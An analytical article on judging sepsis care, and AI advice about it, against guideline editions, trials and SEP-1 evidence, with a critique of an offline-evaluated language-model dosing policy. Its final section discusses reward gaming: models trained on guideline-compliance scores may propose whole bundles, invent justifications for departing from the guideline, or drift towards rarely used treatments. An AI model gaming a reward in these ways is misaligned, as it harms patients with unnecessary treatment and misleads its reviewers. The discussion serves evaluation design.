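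The sepsis panel's advice covers how to give a muscle relaxant once a clinician has decided to use one. Suppose a deeply sedated patient with sepsis and ARDS has a PaO2/FiO2 ratio of 90 and gets a continuous infusion 12 hours after onset. This follows the ATS suggestion but not the sepsis panel's preference for intermittent doses. It doesn't necessarily breach the European recommendation against routine use, because the patient may have been carefully selected. If the ratio were 140, ATS would have no recommendation on muscle relaxants.

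A judge should report these findings separately and name the panel behind each one. The ATS quality committee considered none of the new 2024 recommendations suitable for performance measures, so a low score for withholding a muscle relaxant would be hard to defend. If a hospital chose one guideline as its standard before the review, the judge should apply that one. Choosing later could let a reviewer pick whichever guideline supports the verdict they want.

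The appropriate guideline also depends on where the patient was treated. Japan, for instance, has its own, *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Shime, Nakada and colleagues, 2025), so a judge reviewing care in Tokyo may need it as well as the international guideline.

### Matching a MIMIC-IV stay to an edition

Applying the edition in force at the time requires the date of the stay, which MIMIC-IV obscures to protect privacy. The third version of the database covers 2008 to 2022, while earlier versions stop at 2019. Its curators moved each patient's dates into the future by a random amount. They used the same shift throughout a patient's record, so a judge can still check whether an antibiotic was given within an hour.

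In place of the real date, the database gives each patient a fictional reference year and a three-year band that contains the corresponding real year. For a stay in the reference year, the possible sepsis editions are:

| Real years | Sepsis edition |
|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008 |
| 2011–2013 | 2008 or 2012 |
| 2014–2016 | 2012 |
| 2017–2019 | 2016 |
| 2020–2022 | 2016 or 2021 |

If the ICU stay was not in the patient's reference year, the judge has to shift the band by the difference in years. For example, if the reference year is 2150, the band is 2017–2019 and the stay is in 2152, the stay took place between 2019 and 2021. The 2021 edition appeared in October 2021, so the 2016 edition probably applied, but this isn't certain.

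The judge can handle an inexact date like any other missing fact, by applying both editions and checking whether the verdict changes. For antibiotics in septic shock the verdict stays the same, because both editions set a goal of one hour. For the 58-year-old given hydrocortisone, the panel's preference differs between editions, so the judge should report that it can't tell which edition the clinician had. Even with an exact date, it would be sensible to allow a few months after publication, since a new edition takes time to enter practice.

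All stays in this version of MIMIC-IV predate the 2026 sepsis edition, and many also predate the 2018 PADIS guideline. The main ARDSNet trial was published in 2000, before any of the stays. Oracle's prompt doesn't specify editions, so Oracle could judge a clinician's decision from 2010 against advice written later.

### Judging past care and present advice

A clinician's decision should be judged against the guideline and evidence available when it was made, but whether an AI system's advice is right today should be judged against the current guideline and any important evidence published since, even if the patient's record is ten years old.

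Suppose a clinician treating a 72-year-old with septic shock in 2018 set a MAP target of 65, which was correct under the 2016 edition. An AI system that now reads the same record and proposes 60–65 is following the 2026 edition. A judge that used only the 2016 edition would mark the AI's target as too low, while one that used only the 2026 edition might fault the clinician for not using a lower range that the panel hadn't yet suggested.

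Benchmarks can easily confuse whether an action was appropriate at the time with whether it would be advised now. In RealICU, for example, the answer key for AI agents consists largely of actions that clinicians took. An action that was acceptable in 2012 may no longer be the best advice, and a newer treatment may be missing from the key because nobody used it then. A safer design would give each action a separate label for each question and record the guideline edition used for each label.

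Reviewers also need to know when an AI system gave its advice. If it answered in January 2026, a reviewer in December shouldn't fault the answer for missing an edition published that spring. But if the hospital is still using the system in December, the system's failure to follow the new edition is a problem.

### Eighteen questions from the 2021 edition

Published tests of language models go out of date for the same reason. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Medical Information Generated by ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kutbi, Abou-Bakr and Haidar, December 2025) compared GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 using 18 questions based on the 2021 sepsis guideline. When the study appeared, that edition was still current but both models were already old. The panel replaced the guideline a few months later.

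Seven intensive care physicians scored each answer without knowing which model had written it. A score of 3 meant correct and complete, 2 meant correct but incomplete or inaccurate, and 1 meant incorrect. Kutbi and colleagues then sorted the answers by average score.

| Average score | Their label | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Perfect | 5 | 3 |
| 2 to below 3 | Nearly perfect | 12 | 14 |
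| 1 to below 2 | Low quality | 1 | 1 |

The difference between the models wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.48). The label "nearly perfect" is generous, because all seven physicians gave a 2 to six of each model's answers in that group. One of those six answers from each model left out the one-hour goal for antibiotics.

The scale also understated a dangerous error. GPT-4o recommended 30 mg of the anticoagulant enoxaparin twice a day for patients with poor kidney function, when the correct dose was 30 mg once a day. Six of the seven physicians still gave the answer a 2.

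Several of the faults would still count against the models under the 2026 edition, because the panel kept the one-hour antibiotic goal, the advice to admit patients to the ICU within six hours and the preference for preventing clots with drugs alone. The corticosteroid question would need checking against the new text, because Kutbi and colleagues criticised answers that gave no steroid dose, and the 2026 recommendation, as SCCM lists it, doesn't include one.

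The study also can't show how well a model knows the 46 statements on new clinical questions, such as the lower blood pressure range for older patients. If researchers stored the edition and statement number with each test question, they could replace the test questions affected by a new edition and rerun the rest on current models.

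## Does following the guideline mean the patient was treated well?

A judge with the right edition and a complete record can establish that care followed the guideline. People often take that to mean the patient was treated well, but it is only one of three claims that are easy to confuse:

- **The recommended treatment helps on average.** Randomised trials can test this.
- **Hospitals that follow the guideline more often have better results.** Testing this means comparing hospitals that also differ in their patients and staff.
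- **This patient was treated well.** This depends on the patient's circumstances and on what the clinician knew at the time.

Any of these can be true when the others are false.

### How a good average can hide harm

Suppose a treatment for shock helps most patients but harms those with a weak heart. The numbers below are invented.

| | Patients | Deaths without treatment | Deaths with treatment |
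|---|---|---|---|
| Normal heart | 800 | 160 (20%) | 120 (15%) |
| Weak heart | 200 | 60 (30%) | 72 (36%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 220 (22%) | 192 (19.2%) |

A trial in patients like these would find fewer deaths with treatment, and a panel could reasonably recommend it for everyone. A hospital that treated all 1,000 patients would have 100% adherence and 192 deaths. A hospital that treated only the 800 with normal hearts would have 80% adherence and 180 deaths, so the hospital with fewer deaths would get the lower adherence score.

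Nobody can identify the harmed group from the average alone, and researchers who look for one may find differences due to chance. For example, PEEP may have opposite effects in two types of ARDS, but that subgroup result still needs its own trial.

### Three trials of protocol-directed care

Researchers have already tested on a large scale whether following a detailed sepsis protocol saves lives. In 2001 Rivers and colleagues reported a trial of early goal-directed therapy (EGDT) at one emergency department in Detroit. For six hours, staff adjusted fluids, vasopressors, blood transfusions and a heart stimulant to reach set targets. Measuring two of the targets, central venous pressure and the oxygen saturation of blood returning to the heart, required a catheter in a large vein. Far fewer patients died with EGDT, and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign included it in its guidelines starting in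 2004.

Three much larger trials then compared EGDT with usual care, in which doctors chose the treatment themselves. *Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock* (Gupta, Hartigan and colleagues, 2015) compares these trials with the original.

| Trial | Where | Patients | Deaths with EGDT | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, 2001 | One US hospital | 263 | 30.5% in hospital | 46.5% in hospital |
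| ProCESS, 2014 | 31 US hospitals | 1,341 | 21.0% by 60 days | 18.9% by 60 days |
| ARISE, 2014 | 51 hospitals, mostly in Australia and New Zealand | 1,591 | 18.6% by 90 days | 18.8% by 90 days |
| ProMISe, 2015 | 56 English hospitals | 1,251 | 29.5% by 90 days | 29.2% by 90 days |

ProCESS also had a third group, treated under a simpler protocol that didn't require the catheter. Its mortality was 18.2%, according to *Management of septic shock* (Cabrera and Pinsky, 2015). *Early, Goal-Directed Therapy for Septic Shock* (Rowan, Angus and colleagues, 2017) pooled the patient data from the three later trials. By 90 days, 24.9% of patients had died with EGDT and 25.4% with usual care (odds ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.14). EGDT patients spent slightly longer in intensive care and cost more to treat.

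The 2012 sepsis guideline still recommended the EGDT targets while these trials were running. A judge applying that edition would have marked down the care of many patients in the usual-care groups for missing the targets, although patients in those groups survived just as often as patients given EGDT.

The trials tested whether the extra steps in EGDT helped patients who were already getting prompt antibiotics and fluid. They don't show that the rest of the guideline was useless, because both groups received most of it. In ARISE the median time to antibiotics was 70 minutes with EGDT and 67 with usual care. Usual-care patients in ProCESS averaged 2.1 litres of fluid before randomisation and 2.3 litres in the six hours after it. *Evolution of Sepsis Management in the Emergency Department* (Mansoor, Ghassan and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the difference from the 2001 result to improvements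 in ordinary care.

Rowan and colleagues also checked whether the effect of EGDT varied with 22 characteristics of patients and hospitals. According to a Medthority summary, they found a benefit in patients with severe chronic lung disease and harm in those with chronic liver disease. With 22 checks at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance, so neither finding is a good basis for judging a patient's care.

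### Opposite conclusions about SEP-1

No one has randomised patients or hospitals to SEP-1, the US measure of early sepsis care, so the evidence is observational. Ford, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, found 12 studies that compared compliant with noncompliant care. Five found a significant survival benefit, at least in some patients, and seven did not. Ford and colleagues rated none of the studies at low risk of bias.

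Even the favourable studies differ on which patients benefit. One found fewer deaths with compliant care only among patients without septic shock, and another only among patients with septic shock.

The largest favourable study, *Effects of Compliance with the Early Management Bundle (SEP-1) on Mortality Changes* (Townsend, Phillips and colleagues, 2022), matched 122,870 Medicare patients who received compliant care with the same number who did not. Within 30 days, 21.81% of the compliant group and 27.48% of the noncompliant group had died, a difference of 5.67 percentage points. Stricter matching on recorded characteristics reduced the difference by over a quarter, to 4.06 points. It might well shrink further if patients could also be matched on unrecorded characteristics.

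Another study in the review covered 252,599 Medicare patients but compared hospitals' compliance rates instead of individual patients' care. After adjusting for factors such as nurse staffing, it found no association between compliance and 30-day mortality (odds ratio 0.98, 0.97 to 1.00). This comparison tests more directly whether hospitals that comply more have better results, and here their results were little or no better.

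Researchers can also compare mortality before and after SEP-1 began in October 2015, which avoids comparing easy patients with difficult ones. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* (2021) reports that 20.3% of patients with suspected sepsis died before SEP-1 and 20.4% after. Adjusting for severity of illness did not change the result. In Ford and colleagues' review, only one of five before-and-after studies found a benefit, and that study didn't account for whether mortality was already falling.

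Defenders of SEP-1 rely heavily on the Medicare matching study. An article on MDedge cites it to argue that SEP-1 care "saves lives", a causal claim that matching alone can't establish.

### Easy patients get timely care

A patient with a fever, a cough and low blood pressure is easy to diagnose with sepsis. A confused patient with no fever and a failing heart is much harder, and also more likely to die. This can make timely care look effective when it does nothing. In another invented example, the risk of death depends only on how difficult the patient is to diagnose:

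| | Timely care | Late care |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to diagnose (10% die) | 80 patients, 8 deaths | 20 patients, 2 deaths |
| Hard to diagnose (30% die) | 20 patients, 6 deaths | 80 patients, 24 deaths |
| Everyone | 100 patients, 14 deaths | 100 patients, 26 deaths |

Timely care appears to cut mortality from 26% to 14%, but within each row the death rate is the same whether or not care was timely. This is confounding, in which a factor that affects both treatment and outcome creates a misleading link between them.

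In *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025) had clinicians read the charts of 590 sepsis patients at four US teaching hospitals. Care that did not comply with SEP-1 was more common in patients who were confused, had no fever or needed a bedside procedure such as a breathing tube. The main problem turned out to be something other than a bacterial infection in 32.9% of noncompliant cases and 21.2% of compliant cases.

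The researchers then adjusted for these differences in stages. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with compliant care.

| Cumulative adjustment | Odds ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 (0.37–0.98) |
| Age, other illnesses and similar background | 0.71 (0.42–1.18) |
| Source of infection | 0.71 (0.43–1.20) |
| How ill the patient was | 0.86 (0.50–1.49) |
| Difficulty of diagnosis and treatment | 1.08 (0.61–1.91) |

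The odds ratio in the first row is 0.60, but the published counts (40 deaths among 335 compliant cases and 41 among 255 others) give 0.71, perhaps because the models already allowed for differences between the hospitals. The apparent benefit still disappears, but the last interval is wide enough to include substantial benefit or harm.

In patients with septic shock, the odds ratio barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.53 (0.21 to 1.29). Confounding may therefore explain the SEP-1 results better for milder sepsis than for the patients mostly treated in ICUs. Rhee and colleagues consider their findings most relevant to patients without shock.

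Confounding can also work in the other direction. In one study that Ford and colleagues reviewed, 35.7% of patients with compliant care died, compared with 24.8% of the rest. Compliance seems to have been more common among sicker patients. Adjustment changed the odds ratio for death from 1.61 to 0.72, with no clear benefit or harm.

The most common reasons for failing SEP-1 in Rhee and colleagues' study were too little fluid (31.0%) and a missing repeat lactate test (19.6%), while late antibiotics accounted for only 16.5%. SEP-1 is all-or-nothing, so a patient's care fails if either a blood test or an antibiotic is late, although only the antibiotic delay is likely to affect survival.

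### Should guidelines be the yardstick?

One clear advantage of guidelines over a reviewer's private opinion is that everyone can read them beforehand and argue with them. In 2023 the Infectious Diseases Society of America and five other organisations publicly recommended replacing SEP-1 with measures based on outcomes. But such objections can take years to succeed. Medicare went ahead with tying hospital payments to SEP-1, starting in fiscal year 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *SEP-1 does not affect mortality, study suggests*.

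The guidelines are based on evidence, but for most sepsis recommendations the certainty of that evidence is low or very low. A judge applying them is often checking whether care matched a panel's best guess. Dozens of specialists vote on that guess after a systematic review, so it is still usually more reliable than one reviewer's.

A written rule should also make raters more consistent, but how much depends on how precise the rule is. With a tidal volume limit, all raters who have the patient's correct height get the same answer. Abstractors applying SEP-1 often disagreed about the start time from which treatment deadlines are counted.

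The main objection is that recommendations are written for average patients. Guideline panels can reply that they allow for exceptions in their remarks and by making most of their advice conditional. This is a good defence of the guidelines, but it only helps a judge that reads the remarks and accepts a documented reason for departing from the advice.

Guidelines also don't cover some decisions, such as the proposal to give concentrated salt to a patient with high sodium. In such cases, a judge can report "no guidance" and assess the likely harm separately.

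Another concern is box-ticking. In a passage quoted by REBEL EM's *Effect of Sepsis Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance and Implementation on Mortality*, Ford and colleagues warn that an all-or-nothing mandate "may disempower clinicians from providing personalized care". The best reply is that the scoring rule is at fault. A judge could report each recommendation separately, with its strength and certainty, so that a missed lactate test would not cancel out prompt antibiotics.

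### Scoring decisions by estimated outcomes

The main alternative is to estimate which treatment gives this patient the best chance of survival, whatever the guideline advises. In principle, this avoids the problem of averages and covers cases the panel never considered. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) shows the current state of this method.

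The system makes a decision every four hours. Qwen3-4B, a small language model fine-tuned on clinicians' recorded choices, proposes eight combinations of vasopressor and fluid dose, usually with some repeats. A separate numerical model, trained on which patients survived, makes two estimates of each option's value and picks the best option, favoring those where the two estimates agree. Surviving to the end of the hospital stay scores +1 and dying scores −1, with the score shrunk toward zero by 1% for each four-hour step before the outcome.

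On 500 patients from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, the system's estimated value was 0.881 and the clinicians' was 0.667, a gain of 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300).

The system treated no patients, so this number comes from reweighting patients treated by clinicians. At each step, the method divides the system's probability of choosing the recorded treatment by the clinicians' probability of choosing it. If the system would choose it 60% of the time and clinicians 30%, the ratio is 2. The ratios multiply over the stay, so ten such steps give a patient a weight of 1,024. The result therefore depends almost entirely on patients whose recorded treatment resembles the system's choices. The method then uses the weighted patients' outcomes to correct a baseline from a model of expected outcomes.

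For the result to reflect a real benefit, several assumptions have to hold:

- **The data include everything that influenced both treatment and survival.** The system uses 20 variables, such as blood pressure, lactate and total fluid so far. They don't include age, body weight, heart failure or the source of infection. If a doctor gave less fluid because of a weak heart, the method may blame the smaller volume for the death.
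- **Clinicians often gave similar patients the treatments the system prefers.** By the end of the stay, the 500 patients carried as much information as 1.9 equally weighted ones, and a single patient had two thirds of the total weight.
- **The statistical models are accurate.** The method needs a good model either of what clinicians do or of how patients fare. The confidence interval treats both as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from fitting them.
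- **Hospital survival is the right goal.** A patient who leaves hospital severely disabled scores the same as one who recovers fully.

The size of the gain is itself a reason to doubt it. Pei and colleagues caution that their values aren't changes in mortality, but a rough conversion is possible. For a stay of average length, just under ten decisions, the clinicians' value of 0.667 corresponds to about 14% of patients dying, close to the 15.2% who actually died. The system's value of 0.881 corresponds to about 2%. Nothing in the sepsis trials suggests that better doses of fluid and vasopressor could prevent nearly nine in ten deaths.

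The same method also gave impossible scores on a scale from −1 to +1: −1.498 for choosing doses at random and 1.022 for a version of the system without the agreement rule. A second method, which uses only the model's predictions of expected outcomes, gave a less extreme gain of 0.118, but those predictions cover treatments that similar patients may rarely have received.

At a hospital in Beijing, Pei and colleagues kept the language model unchanged, refitted the numerical parts and considered only vasopressor doses. The gain among 571 patients was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Random dosing and the clinicians both scored 0.330, probably in part because the researchers had blended every policy with the clinicians' behaviour to keep the weights stable. The blending also makes the Beijing estimate weak evidence about which doses are better.

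The method is too coarse for some questions a guideline judge has to answer. Its highest fluid level covers everything above about 626 (apparently millilitres) in four hours, so one litre and 2.1 litres would count as the same treatment for the 70 kg patient with septic shock.

In the paper's example, the system recommends continuing high-volume fluid for a patient who has stable blood pressure and a normal lactate and has already received a lot of fluid, and a reviewer reduces the dose. A judge using the sepsis guideline could raise the same concern, because the panel asks clinicians to reassess patients before giving more. Outcome estimates are also weakest for unusual patients, who are rare in both the records and the trials, so the estimates can't easily fill the gaps in a guideline.

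### When the score becomes a training target

Developers can use a judge's scores to train a medical model as well as to test it. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this. It trains a reward model to score each step of a chain of medical reasoning, using labels from a language model that checked the steps against retrieved guidelines and medical literature. Using those scores to choose among candidate answers improved results by up to 13.5%, and a model with 8 billion parameters scored above 80% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

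Checking each step can catch a right answer reached by bad reasoning, which checking only the final answer would miss. But most of the tests were exam questions with one correct option, which can't show whether a model has learned to overtreat. In an ICU, a model could reason that a patient has septic shock and so needs antibiotics, cultures and 30 mL/kg of fluid. Each step after the diagnosis would match a guideline even if the shock was actually caused by a failing heart.

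The reward can also favour proposing too much. Suppose each correct proposal earns one point and each inappropriate one costs c points. If the model thinks a treatment has probability p of being right, proposing it pays on average when

p − c × (1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With no penalty for wrong proposals, the model should propose everything on the list. With a penalty of one point, it should propose anything more likely to be right than wrong. A penalty of four points raises the threshold to 80%. A score based only on the share of recommendations followed has no penalty, so it would reward giving the whole bundle to every patient who might have sepsis.

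There is little direct evidence that models have learned to do this. Shen and colleagues attributed some of RealICU's red flags to agents that recognised part of a syndrome and proposed the full bundle. They didn't count how often this happened or train any model on guideline scores, so the habit could have come from textbooks or from the request for up to five actions.

According to Rhee and colleagues, studies of hospital trends over time collectively link the introduction of SEP-1 to more broad-spectrum antibiotics, more lactate tests and more 30 mL/kg fluid resuscitation, but not to fewer deaths. In the San Diego feedback trial, much of the improvement in meeting the fluid requirement may have come from better documentation. A model under the same pressure to comply could learn to write a plausible reason for every departure from the guideline, which would take no effort.

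Scoring each patient separately can also miss harm to others. *Negative Spillover* (Mann, 2023) discusses a trial in which an extra sepsis alarm appeared to halve deaths in hospital. The alarm may have drawn staff away from patients in the comparison group, although Mann can't show that it did. If a model orders repeat tests for everyone because missing one would lower its score, the nurses who take the blood have less time for the patients who need them most.

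Training on estimated outcomes has a similar problem. When Pei and colleagues let their numerical model choose among all 25 dose combinations, 92% of the ratios hit the method's limit, compared with 47% when it chose from the language model's proposals. With all the combinations available, the model had moved towards treatments that clinicians rarely gave, for which the records provide the least check on the estimate.

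Whichever score developers train on, they need a different test for the finished model. For a guideline-trained model, that test should include patients who look like sepsis cases but have another illness, and patients for whom part of the bundle would be dangerous. Clinicians should label those cases without seeing the training judge's scores, and the scoring should penalize unnecessary treatment.
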